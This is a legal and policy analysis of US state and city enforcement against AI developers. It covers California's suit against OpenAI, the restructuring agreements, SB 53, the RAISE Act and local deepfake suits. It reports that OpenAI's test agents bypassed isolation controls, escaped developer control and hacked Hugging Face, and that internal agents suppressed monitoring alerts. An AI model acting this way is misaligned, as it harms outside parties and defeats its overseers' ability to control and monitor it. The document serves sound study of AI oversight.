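The fifteen attorneys general suggested that OpenAI might have broken state or federal consumer-protection or privacy laws, but they did not name a statute. Applying these laws is difficult because a consumer-protection office needs some connection to the public, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that can hire lawyers and sue for its own losses.

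Computer-crime laws generally apply to someone who knowingly or intentionally enters a system without permission, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face until after the attack had ended. A prosecutor would have to argue either that an agent's apparent purpose counts as the company's, or that an executive who approved a risky test intended the break-in. The first argument is largely untested, and the second looks weak unless internal records show that somebody expected a break-in.

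Data-security laws are also hard to apply to OpenAI, because they mostly require a business to protect the data it holds and to notify people when an outsider gets in, and Hugging Face held the data. Whether California's law on frontier developers required OpenAI to report the intrusion is a separate question.

A deception claim avoids both problems because it concerns OpenAI's promises to its own customers. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and it can compare the company's statements with what it knew about its tests. The gap between 27 and 80 incidents would be useful evidence. OpenAI's best reply may be that the statements made little difference to consumers. That may be true of someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals, but a business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its files would have cared much more.

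The states could also argue that running the tests without adequate safeguards was unfair. People whose information was in the five datasets could not have avoided the intrusion, since they had no dealings with OpenAI's laboratory. But a state would have to show that the intrusion caused them substantial injury or was likely to, and the public accounts do not describe such an injury. The larger danger is a future intrusion by a more capable agent.

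That is probably why California added a claim of public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by a community or many people and does not require the state to find a deceived customer. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk, and the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A public nuisance claim describes the harm better than a consumer claim does, since a developer benefits from a risky test while strangers bear part of the burden.

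The nuisance claim is also the more uncertain one. Governments have sued makers of lead paint and opioids for public nuisance, with mixed results, and in those cases they could point to many people who were already sick. California has one well-documented attack, a count of other incidents and a prediction. OpenAI will presumably say it has fixed the test environment, which would leave less for a judge to stop.

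Much will depend on whether the attack was foreseeable. Bird said in August that "the AI weaponized itself", which makes OpenAI look almost like another victim. Bonta's lawyers reject what they call "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. They describe the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because, they say, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Their legal position is stronger because they blame decisions that people made. OpenAI's defense may help them, because if every major AI lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI should have planned for it.

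Bonta repeated in his November 22 newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. If California wins its nuisance claim, a judge could order OpenAI to remove the danger, and would then have to decide how much isolation and monitoring a hacking test needs.

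## How did two attorneys general gain a say in OpenAI's corporate structure?

OpenAI began as a charity and needed to restructure without a fight with the officials who supervise charities. In October 2025, it therefore signed an agreement about safety with California, and Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. Under the agreements, a nonprofit board chooses the company's directors, and a committee of that board can stop a model's release. California's agreement was already in place when the state subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026. Neither state appears to have gone to court over the terms.

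### Why other states lacked this leverage

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors if they neglect its purpose, so state law gives that job mainly to the attorney general. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings could therefore act without first finding a Delaware consumer who had been misled.

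California's authority comes from a statute on charitable trusts, which also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets there, according to its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Department of Justice. An attorney general in Alabama or Florida could investigate how ChatGPT affected local users but had no comparable authority over the nonprofit.

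Private critics had even less power. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The attorney general's office refused, as OpenAI told a federal court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), so Musk had to rely on his own lawsuit.

### How OpenAI's plan changed

Since 2019 OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit company that its nonprofit managed. In December 2024 it proposed handing the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may put a public purpose ahead of profit. The nonprofit would have kept shares and given money to health care, education and science, but would no longer have overseen the company.

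That plan would have ended nearly all of the attorneys general's oversight of the business, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee. If the new company had ignored its mission, only shareholders could have complained.

Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan emerged, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Her spokesperson said that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). In California, nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Attorney General Rob Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI then announced that the nonprofit would stay in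 control after all. Ten days later, its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

The attorneys general had leverage without having to prove that OpenAI had broken the law, because OpenAI wanted to raise billions of dollars and investors would have been wary of a structure that a state might ask a judge to undo. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, later acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussions with the two states. Musk's lawsuit and the petition also pushed OpenAI in that direction, but Taylor's acknowledgment is still better evidence of official influence than exists for Grok's Vote.gov link.

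### The September 2025 letter

Bonta and Jennings also used the review to press OpenAI about ChatGPT. On September 5, 2025, eleven days after 44 attorneys general warned chatbot makers about children, the two wrote separately to OpenAI's board. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that they had met the company's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, earlier that week.

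The attorneys general cited reports linking chatbots to recent suicides and reminded OpenAI's board that its restructuring was "subject to review". They linked the two through OpenAI's mission. "Before we get to benefiting", they wrote in a letter quoted in Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*, OpenAI had to make sure that it had adequate safety measures "to not harm". This is a sensible reading of a charity's duty to benefit humanity, and it let them raise product safety in what was formally a review of corporate structure.

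Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta openly said the pending review gave OpenAI an incentive beyond user safety to change ChatGPT. Altman and other senior executives met him that month. The review and the lawsuit over the California teenager's death may therefore have helped bring about ChatGPT's parental controls.

The final agreement with California addresses the letter's concern only weakly. OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which it could do with almost any measure.

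### What OpenAI agreed to

California signed its memorandum on October 27, 2025, and Delaware announced its "Statement of No Objection" the next day. Both states agreed not to oppose the restructuring in exchange for OpenAI's commitments. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a special class of shares that gives its board the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and the power to remove them.

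The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help criminals hack hospitals, and another month of work on safeguards would cost OpenAI $500 million in sales. The directors may weigh how the delay would affect humanity, but not the lost sales. The rule has an obvious loophole, though, because a director could present a commercial argument as one about the mission by saying that OpenAI needs the money to build beneficial AI, or that a less careful competitor will get ahead.

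The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives all the safety information that the company's directors get.

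California must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to any of these changes:

- a change in who controls the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a loss of the foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or another material cut in its special shareholder rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The state can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. OpenAI must also warn California before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, and senior company staff must be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter. The memorandum gives the state three weeks' notice of a plan to move the headquarters, but it contains no specific duty to report a dangerous model or a security incident, so officials could learn of an escaped AI agent from the news.

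Only the memorandum's two parties, California's attorney general and the foundation, can enforce it in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end it alone. It sets no fines, so the state would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to do what it promised. The company that builds the models is not a party, so California would have to act through the foundation or rely on other law. The state could, for example, accuse the foundation's directors of neglecting their duty to the charity, though judges tend to defer to directors who can show they considered a decision in good faith.

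### Are the terms too weak?

Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject an earlier version of the deal. When they accepted the final one, the consumer group's co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory," The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

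The overlap between the two boards supports Weissman's view. At first, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The foundation can fire a company director who puts profit ahead of safety, but most of the voters would be that director's colleagues, and some would be judging their own decisions. The agreements require training for directors who serve on both boards, which seems a weak remedy for a conflict of interest.

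Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides which directors qualify. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo held shares.

Not For Private Gain raises the further problem that holders of two-thirds of the company's shares can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Other shareholders would find it hard to do this without the foundation's support. The foundation held about 26% of the shares in October 2025 and Microsoft about 27%, so the others couldn't reach two-thirds without one of them. To outvote the foundation, they would need about 90% of the shares it doesn't own. The risk would grow if new share sales shrank the foundation's stake.

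The committee's powers are also partly secret. Its right to approve safety decisions must be "consistent with current practice", but OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's authority, or the contract that gives it the approval right. If "current practice" meant reviewing finished models before release, OpenAI might never ask the committee about a dangerous test.

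Bonta and Jennings answered that they had secured real concessions and would enforce them. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta's office negotiated extensively and obtained terms under which "safety will be prioritized". Jennings warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". They can also fairly point out that OpenAI's first proposal would have left the nonprofit with no special control. Even Not For Private Gain, which thinks the restructuring betrayed OpenAI's mission, considers the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan. A lawsuit to block the restructuring might have won more concessions, but the states could also have lost.

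### The agreements in 2026

Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the safety committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody at OpenAI had pushed back. His testimony weakens the claim that the nonprofit never restrains the business. But Kolter did not say when or why the committee acted, and the agreements, which preserved powers it already had, may have played no part in the delays.

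OpenAI also had to appoint a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that on June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed hacking tests three days later, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed.

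The coalition argues that the agreements were meant to govern decisions like these. The decisions fall within the committee's oversight of model development. But the mission-only rule binds directors, not the engineers who decide whether to restart a test, and the power to halt a release does little to prevent damage by an unreleased model. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

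The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. The foundation is entitled to reasonable staff and resources from the company for free, so it could fix this weakness without a new agreement.

It is unclear whether Delaware's subpoena over the break-in or California's lawsuit relied on the 2025 terms. The quarterly meetings should at least have given both offices a chance to question executives, but neither office has published what OpenAI told it.

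OpenAI's planned share offering could give the states another chance to influence its structure. OpenAI would have to give California 21 days' notice before weakening the foundation's special share rights or its power to appoint directors, which bankers or investors might request. Selling ordinary shares to the public would not necessarily require notice, because the foundation could keep both. As of September, Not For Private Gain knew of no step that had triggered the notice requirement, and it wanted OpenAI to confirm that the foundation would keep its powers after the offering.

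The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that ten attorneys general instead wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales, asking it to examine Altman's business dealings before the offering. Any state can send such a letter, but the commission decides what to do with it.

### Could states do the same to other developers?

Attorneys general cannot use this method on Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, because none of them began as a charity. Anthropic comes closest, since it is a public benefit corporation like OpenAI. But attorneys general supervise charities, and under Delaware law the right to sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose belongs mainly to shareholders. A state could supervise a charity that Google or Meta funds, but that would give it no say over the company's models.

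States have to use ordinary law against these companies, as California did with xAI over Grok's sexual images. In August 2026, Delaware joined a $12.1 billion multistate consumer-protection settlement with Meta that also requires child-safety reforms (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings announces largest Big Tech settlement in history*, 2026). Consumer law can therefore bring in far more money than the OpenAI review did, and also change products. But the Meta settlement came almost three years after 33 states sued the company over Instagram, while Jennings got OpenAI's commitments in just over a year without suing.

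The states had the most leverage over OpenAI before they agreed not to object to its restructuring. California reserved its other rights and made its consent depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it, so it can reopen the matter if that information proves false. Otherwise, it must wait for OpenAI to break a promise or seek another major change in its structure.

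## What do state AI laws add to these officials' powers?

New state AI laws let an attorney general hold a developer to its own published safety plan without proving that it misled anyone. California's law already does this, and New York's will from January 1, 2027. But OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face probably wasn't a reportable incident under the definition both laws use, and no attorney general appears to have won a penalty under either one. The AI laws in Texas and Colorado are less useful against the makers of general-purpose models.

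### Four laws compared

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a survey by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes California as the first state to regulate frontier developers directly.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), sets an effective date of January 1, 2027.

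Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement also starts on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. So only the California and Texas laws are in force in December 2026.

California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) closely resembles New York's (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Texas and Colorado regulate different things.

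| Law | Who must comply | What they must publish or disclose | Incidents to report, and how fast | Maximum penalty | Time to cure | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | "Critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | None | Attorney general; employees, over retaliation |
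| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same documents, plus an ownership statement filed with the state | The same incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None | Attorney general |
| Texas HB 149 (in force) | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas | Nothing from most developers; state agencies and health-care providers must tell people when they use AI | None | $200,000 per violation that cannot be cured, and $40,000 a day for a continuing one | 60 days | Attorney general |
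| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) | Businesses that make or use software to help decide about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters | Developers document the software for business customers, who must tell consumers about it and explain unfavorable decisions | None | $20,000 per violation | 60 days where a cure is possible, until 2030; not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations | Attorney general |

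The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* mostly forbids building AI for a bad purpose, which is hard to prove. It bans developing a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Families and states have accused chatbot makers of carelessness and of putting engagement first, but that is different from wanting users to hurt themselves. The act also bans systems built with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse images or illegal deepfakes. xAI could easily show that it built Grok for other purposes too, such as answering questions and writing code.

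Texas also can't collect a penalty under its AI law over a system that nobody has deployed, which would rule out a penalty over an unreleased model that escaped from a test. Ordinary consumer law, which Texas used against Pieces Technologies in 2024, remains the state's better option.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes a chatbot if its usage policy forbids using its output for decisions about things like jobs or loans and nobody markets or intends it for those decisions. A developer of a general-purpose model can therefore avoid most of the law by writing such a policy. The earlier act was stricter, imposing a duty of reasonable care and requiring annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that legislators dropped both.

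SB 243, a separate California law passed in 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also lets injured users sue.

### How a safety plan becomes an enforceable promise

Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The plan must address ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

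The largest developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily. Now they must also "comply with" them, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't.

Suppose a company's plan says that outside biologists will check whether each new model could help someone make a weapon, and the company skips the check to launch before a competitor. Under ordinary consumer law, the state would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affected their choices. This could be difficult, because few people read a safety plan before using a chatbot. Under SB 53, skipping the check is itself the violation, so the state doesn't need to find a consumer who was hurt or deceived.

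SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company is following its plan. A company has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

The obvious weakness is that companies write their own plans. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less, much as Pieces could comply with its Texas settlement by deleting its hallucination rate from its advertising. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for tests, and a company may weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the plan must still cover all ten subjects, and weakening it publicly would attract criticism. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California only requires them to describe how they approach it. Because a company can hardly break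 a vague promise, New York's wording should help its attorney general.

The state also has to discover that a company broke its plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check. The group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Mission Local notes that SB 53 does not require outside audits. An earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have required them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

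Officials get some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found in using their own models internally, normally every three months. Late amendments to the bill made these summaries confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The summaries could alert the state to a dangerous practice before it causes harm, though each company decides what to include.

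*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the basic approach. It argues that companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state should let them design their own safeguards and then check their claims about those safeguards. It also says California needs to become better at evaluating models, which concedes part of the critics' point. Several of the report's writers and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all independent.

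### What whistleblowers gain

SB 53 makes it easier for some employees to tell the state about a broken promise. It protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that it has violated the law or that its activities pose a catastrophic danger. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

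SB 53's protection might not help the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed for allegedly sharing information with outside evaluators, because the law doesn't list evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections. Developers often hire outsiders to test their models, so this leaves out people well placed to notice a problem.

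### Did OpenAI have to report the July break-in?

SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The law clearly covers OpenAI, and it also covers unreleased models because its definition of a frontier model depends on the computing power used in training. But the break-in probably wasn't a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four alternative ways.

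**Accessing, changing or taking a frontier model's weights** (the numbers it learns in training) without permission qualifies only if death or bodily injury results. Hugging Face reported access to five customer datasets but to no customer-facing models. Nobody has reported an injury, which would be required even if the agents had taken a model.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the law's list of dangerous conduct. But the risk must be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and reading five datasets came nowhere near that. A fall in a company's share value wouldn't count toward the $1 billion. A prosecutor could argue that smaller harm is enough once a risk of that size begins to come true, but the more natural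 reading requires the catastrophe itself.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no report of either.

**Deceiving the developer.** This is the only alternative that requires no actual harm, and it is the closest fit. It has three conditions:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
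- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.
- The way it did so showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, but bypassing a control isn't necessarily deception. An agent deceives nobody by using an open network route, though it arguably does if it disguises its traffic as routine maintenance. The exception may not apply, because the evaluation the agents were in was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. It is easier to argue that the third condition is met, because hundreds of agents attacked a real company for days.

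California officials decided that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That seems right on the public facts, but the incident could meet the threshold if detailed logs showed agents hiding their activity from OpenAI.

A better candidate may be the behavior OpenAI reported in October, when it said that agents doing its internal work had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Those agents were not being tested, so the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether OpenAI reported this to the Office of Emergency Services.

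New York's shorter deadline would not have mattered, because the RAISE Act defines a reportable incident by the same four alternatives as California's law, and neither state's deadline starts unless an event meets one of them. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on July 21, the day it disclosed the break-in, it would have had until July 24 to tell New York and until August 5 to tell California.

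Besides failing to report, a developer can break SB 53 by not following its own framework. If OpenAI's framework had promised to test hacking only in an environment with no route to outside networks, running the July test in an environment with such a route would have been a violation, even if the break-in itself wasn't reportable. To prove this, the attorney general would need the framework in force in July and reliable records of how OpenAI ran the test.

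### Can California fix the definition?

The Assembly analysis shows that legislators narrowed the definition of an incident in late amendments, limiting certain kinds to those that result in harm. Companies therefore don't have to report trivial glitches, but officials may not learn of near misses. Reports of near misses are often the most useful, because officials can act on them before anyone is hurt.

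Other intrusions have also fallen outside SB 53. According to Mission Local, models at Anthropic and Meta accessed outside organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't require a review of what counts as an incident, so legislators would have to take that up themselves. New York's new AI office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, which might let it ask for reports of near misses without a new statute.

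In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had originally opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request is welcome, but it came after the Hugging Face break-in had embarrassed the company and shortly before the year's legislative session ended. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the company's change of position to the break-in.

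It is unclear whether legislators amended the law in response. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November that California still needed to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents, which suggests the gap remained.

### How much could a violation cost?

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny for a leading developer. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualized revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. For the smallest company that can face a penalty, with annual revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

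Penalties for several violations would still be small relative to OpenAI's revenue. If 80 of the losses of control that California alleges had been reportable incidents and OpenAI had reported none of them, it would owe at most $80 million for the missing reports, or about a day and a half of revenue at the same rate. Legislators cut the maximum penalty per violation from the original bill's $10 million to $1 million in the late amendments.

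Consumer law can lead to far larger penalties than SB 53, because the state can try to count a separate violation for each person affected. California's consumer law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a company that misled a million people could owe up to $2.5 billion, or 2,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

Courts would be unlikely to simply award that amount. A judge first has to decide what counts as one violation. A false safety claim on one web page could be a single violation, one for each day it stayed online, or one for each person who read it. Many users of a chatbot never see its maker's safety claims, so the number of users is a poor measure of how many people the company misled.

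The $2,500 is also a maximum. California judges must consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was willful, and what the defendant can afford. In a 2022 case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, after removing penalties for sales conversations because the state hadn't proved what was said in them. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, so a penalty in the billions over a claim that did little harm would probably not survive an appeal.

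Even after these reductions, consumer law poses a larger financial threat than SB 53. Colorado treats a breach of its AI law as a deceptive trade practice, which brings it under consumer law. If an employer used hiring software on 10,000 applicants without giving the required notice, and a court counted each applicant as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. A judge could reduce that figure for similar reasons.

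California might try a similar combination. SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws, so the attorney general could argue that a developer that breaks its safety plan also commits an "unlawful" practice under the state's consumer law. The attorney general could then ask for an injunction as well as penalties. A developer would reply that legislators deliberately capped the penalty for this conduct at $1 million and that the state is trying to get around the cap. No court appears to have decided the question.

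### What have the laws produced so far?

No attorney general appears to have announced a penalty or settlement under any of the four laws by early December 2026. That is expected in New York and Colorado, whose laws have not yet taken effect, but California has been able to enforce SB 53 for eleven months.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the company's safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026; Holtzclaw, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026), but it is unclear whether he relies on SB 53 as well as on his deception and nuisance claims. He has good reasons to prefer the older laws behind those claims, which allow larger penalties and an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty when a company breaks its safety plan.

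There is no public incident data yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries starting January 1, 2027, and New York's office will start a year later. California's individual incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but their contents will go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

The summary will combine incidents and leave out names, so readers may not be able to tell which company had a problem. It may also omit the best-known AI incident of 2026, because OpenAI probably didn't have to report it. From the same date, the California attorney general must publish a separate anonymized summary of whistleblowers' reports. That summary could reveal more, since employees can report that a company broke its safety plan even when no incident has occurred.

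### The objection about conflicting rules

AI companies and investors object that each state could write its own rules for the same model. A developer releases one model nationwide, so it might have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or pay lawyers to reconcile the different rules. Even supporters of SB 53 accept some of this objection. Anthropic backed the bill but said it would prefer a federal standard.

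New York answered the objection by adopting much of California's text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators replaced much of the RAISE Act with California's wording but kept several of their own provisions. The two laws now share definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident, and require plans on the same ten subjects. A developer could write one detailed plan for both states and report every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline, which would also satisfy California's 15-day limit. Both states can also let companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard.

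The agreement weakened New York's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Sharing a text helps states avoid conflicting rules, but it also spreads any mistakes in that text. New York copied a definition of an incident that did not cover the later Hugging Face break-in.

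The two laws still differ in some ways. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its AI office and can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file an ownership statement. It can also make new rules, which could widen the differences between the laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law. A third state may therefore interpret similar wording differently.

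These differences create paperwork, but they don't force a company to build its model in two incompatible ways. The objection would be much stronger if one state required a test that another banned, but the California and New York laws don't conflict in that way. The Texas and Colorado laws differ more, mainly because they cover other subjects. A company can document its hiring software for Colorado employers and also publish a plan for catastrophic risks in California.

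## What can cities and counties do?

A city's best way to change an AI product is usually to sue, preferably under state law. San Francisco has helped force eleven websites that make fake nude images of real people to go offline or become unavailable in California, and Baltimore has sued xAI over Grok. Local rules have had less effect. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, has produced few public audits. Philadelphia could do little but complain after an Anthropic model sent its police a false murder tip.

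### San Francisco and the "nudify" websites

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of 16 websites that turned photos of clothed women into realistic nudes. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to his office's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). Some also accepted photos of children.

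San Francisco City Attorney Chiu sued under California's consumer-protection statute, whose ban on "unlawful" practices let him build the case on other laws. His office's amended complaint, *People of the State of California v. Sol Ecom, Inc* (2025), cites state and federal laws against distributing intimate images without consent. Against the sites that accepted photos of children, it also cites laws on obscenity and child pornography.

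Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that a victim would struggle to bring the same case because it is almost impossible to tell which site made a particular picture. The city could sue over what each site offered to everyone. District attorneys, who are county officials, can use the same California statute. In 2020 the state's supreme court let Orange County's district attorney seek penalties from the drug maker Abbott Laboratories for violations outside the county, so a local case can cover violations across California.

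Finding the owners and getting them into court was harder. The amended complaint names people and companies in the United States, Britain, Estonia, Spain and China. When Chiu first sued, Fortune (2024) reported that experts expected many hurdles. So he also asked the judge to order domain registrars, web hosts, payment processors and login providers to stop helping the sites. Some registrars cooperated during the investigation, and by June 2025 ten sites were offline or blocked in California.

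That month Chiu announced a settlement with Briver, a New Mexico company that had run two of the sites. Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again, according to *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). The complaint sought $2,500 per violation, so the payment equals the penalty for 40 violations. The ban probably matters more than the payment, because a popular site would have made far more than 40 images.

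By February 2026, a second defendant had settled and a total of eleven sites had closed. Chiu expected to win by default against at least three companies. His office was still trying to serve papers on the defendant in China.

These results are more concrete than most of what attorneys general have won from AI companies, but the opponents were much weaker. A site that promises to let users "see anyone naked" can't point to millions of harmless uses, as a chatbot maker can. The number of closed sites also overstates the effect, since owners can reopen under other names, and the city's own lawyers told the court that several probably would.

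Chiu sued the people who turned the underlying models into a business, not the companies that made them. He had good reason to, because the people he sued chose the illegal use. According to the complaint, the sites use open-source image models that somebody has trained further on pornography. Even if the original developer adds safeguards to its next release, the older versions keep circulating.

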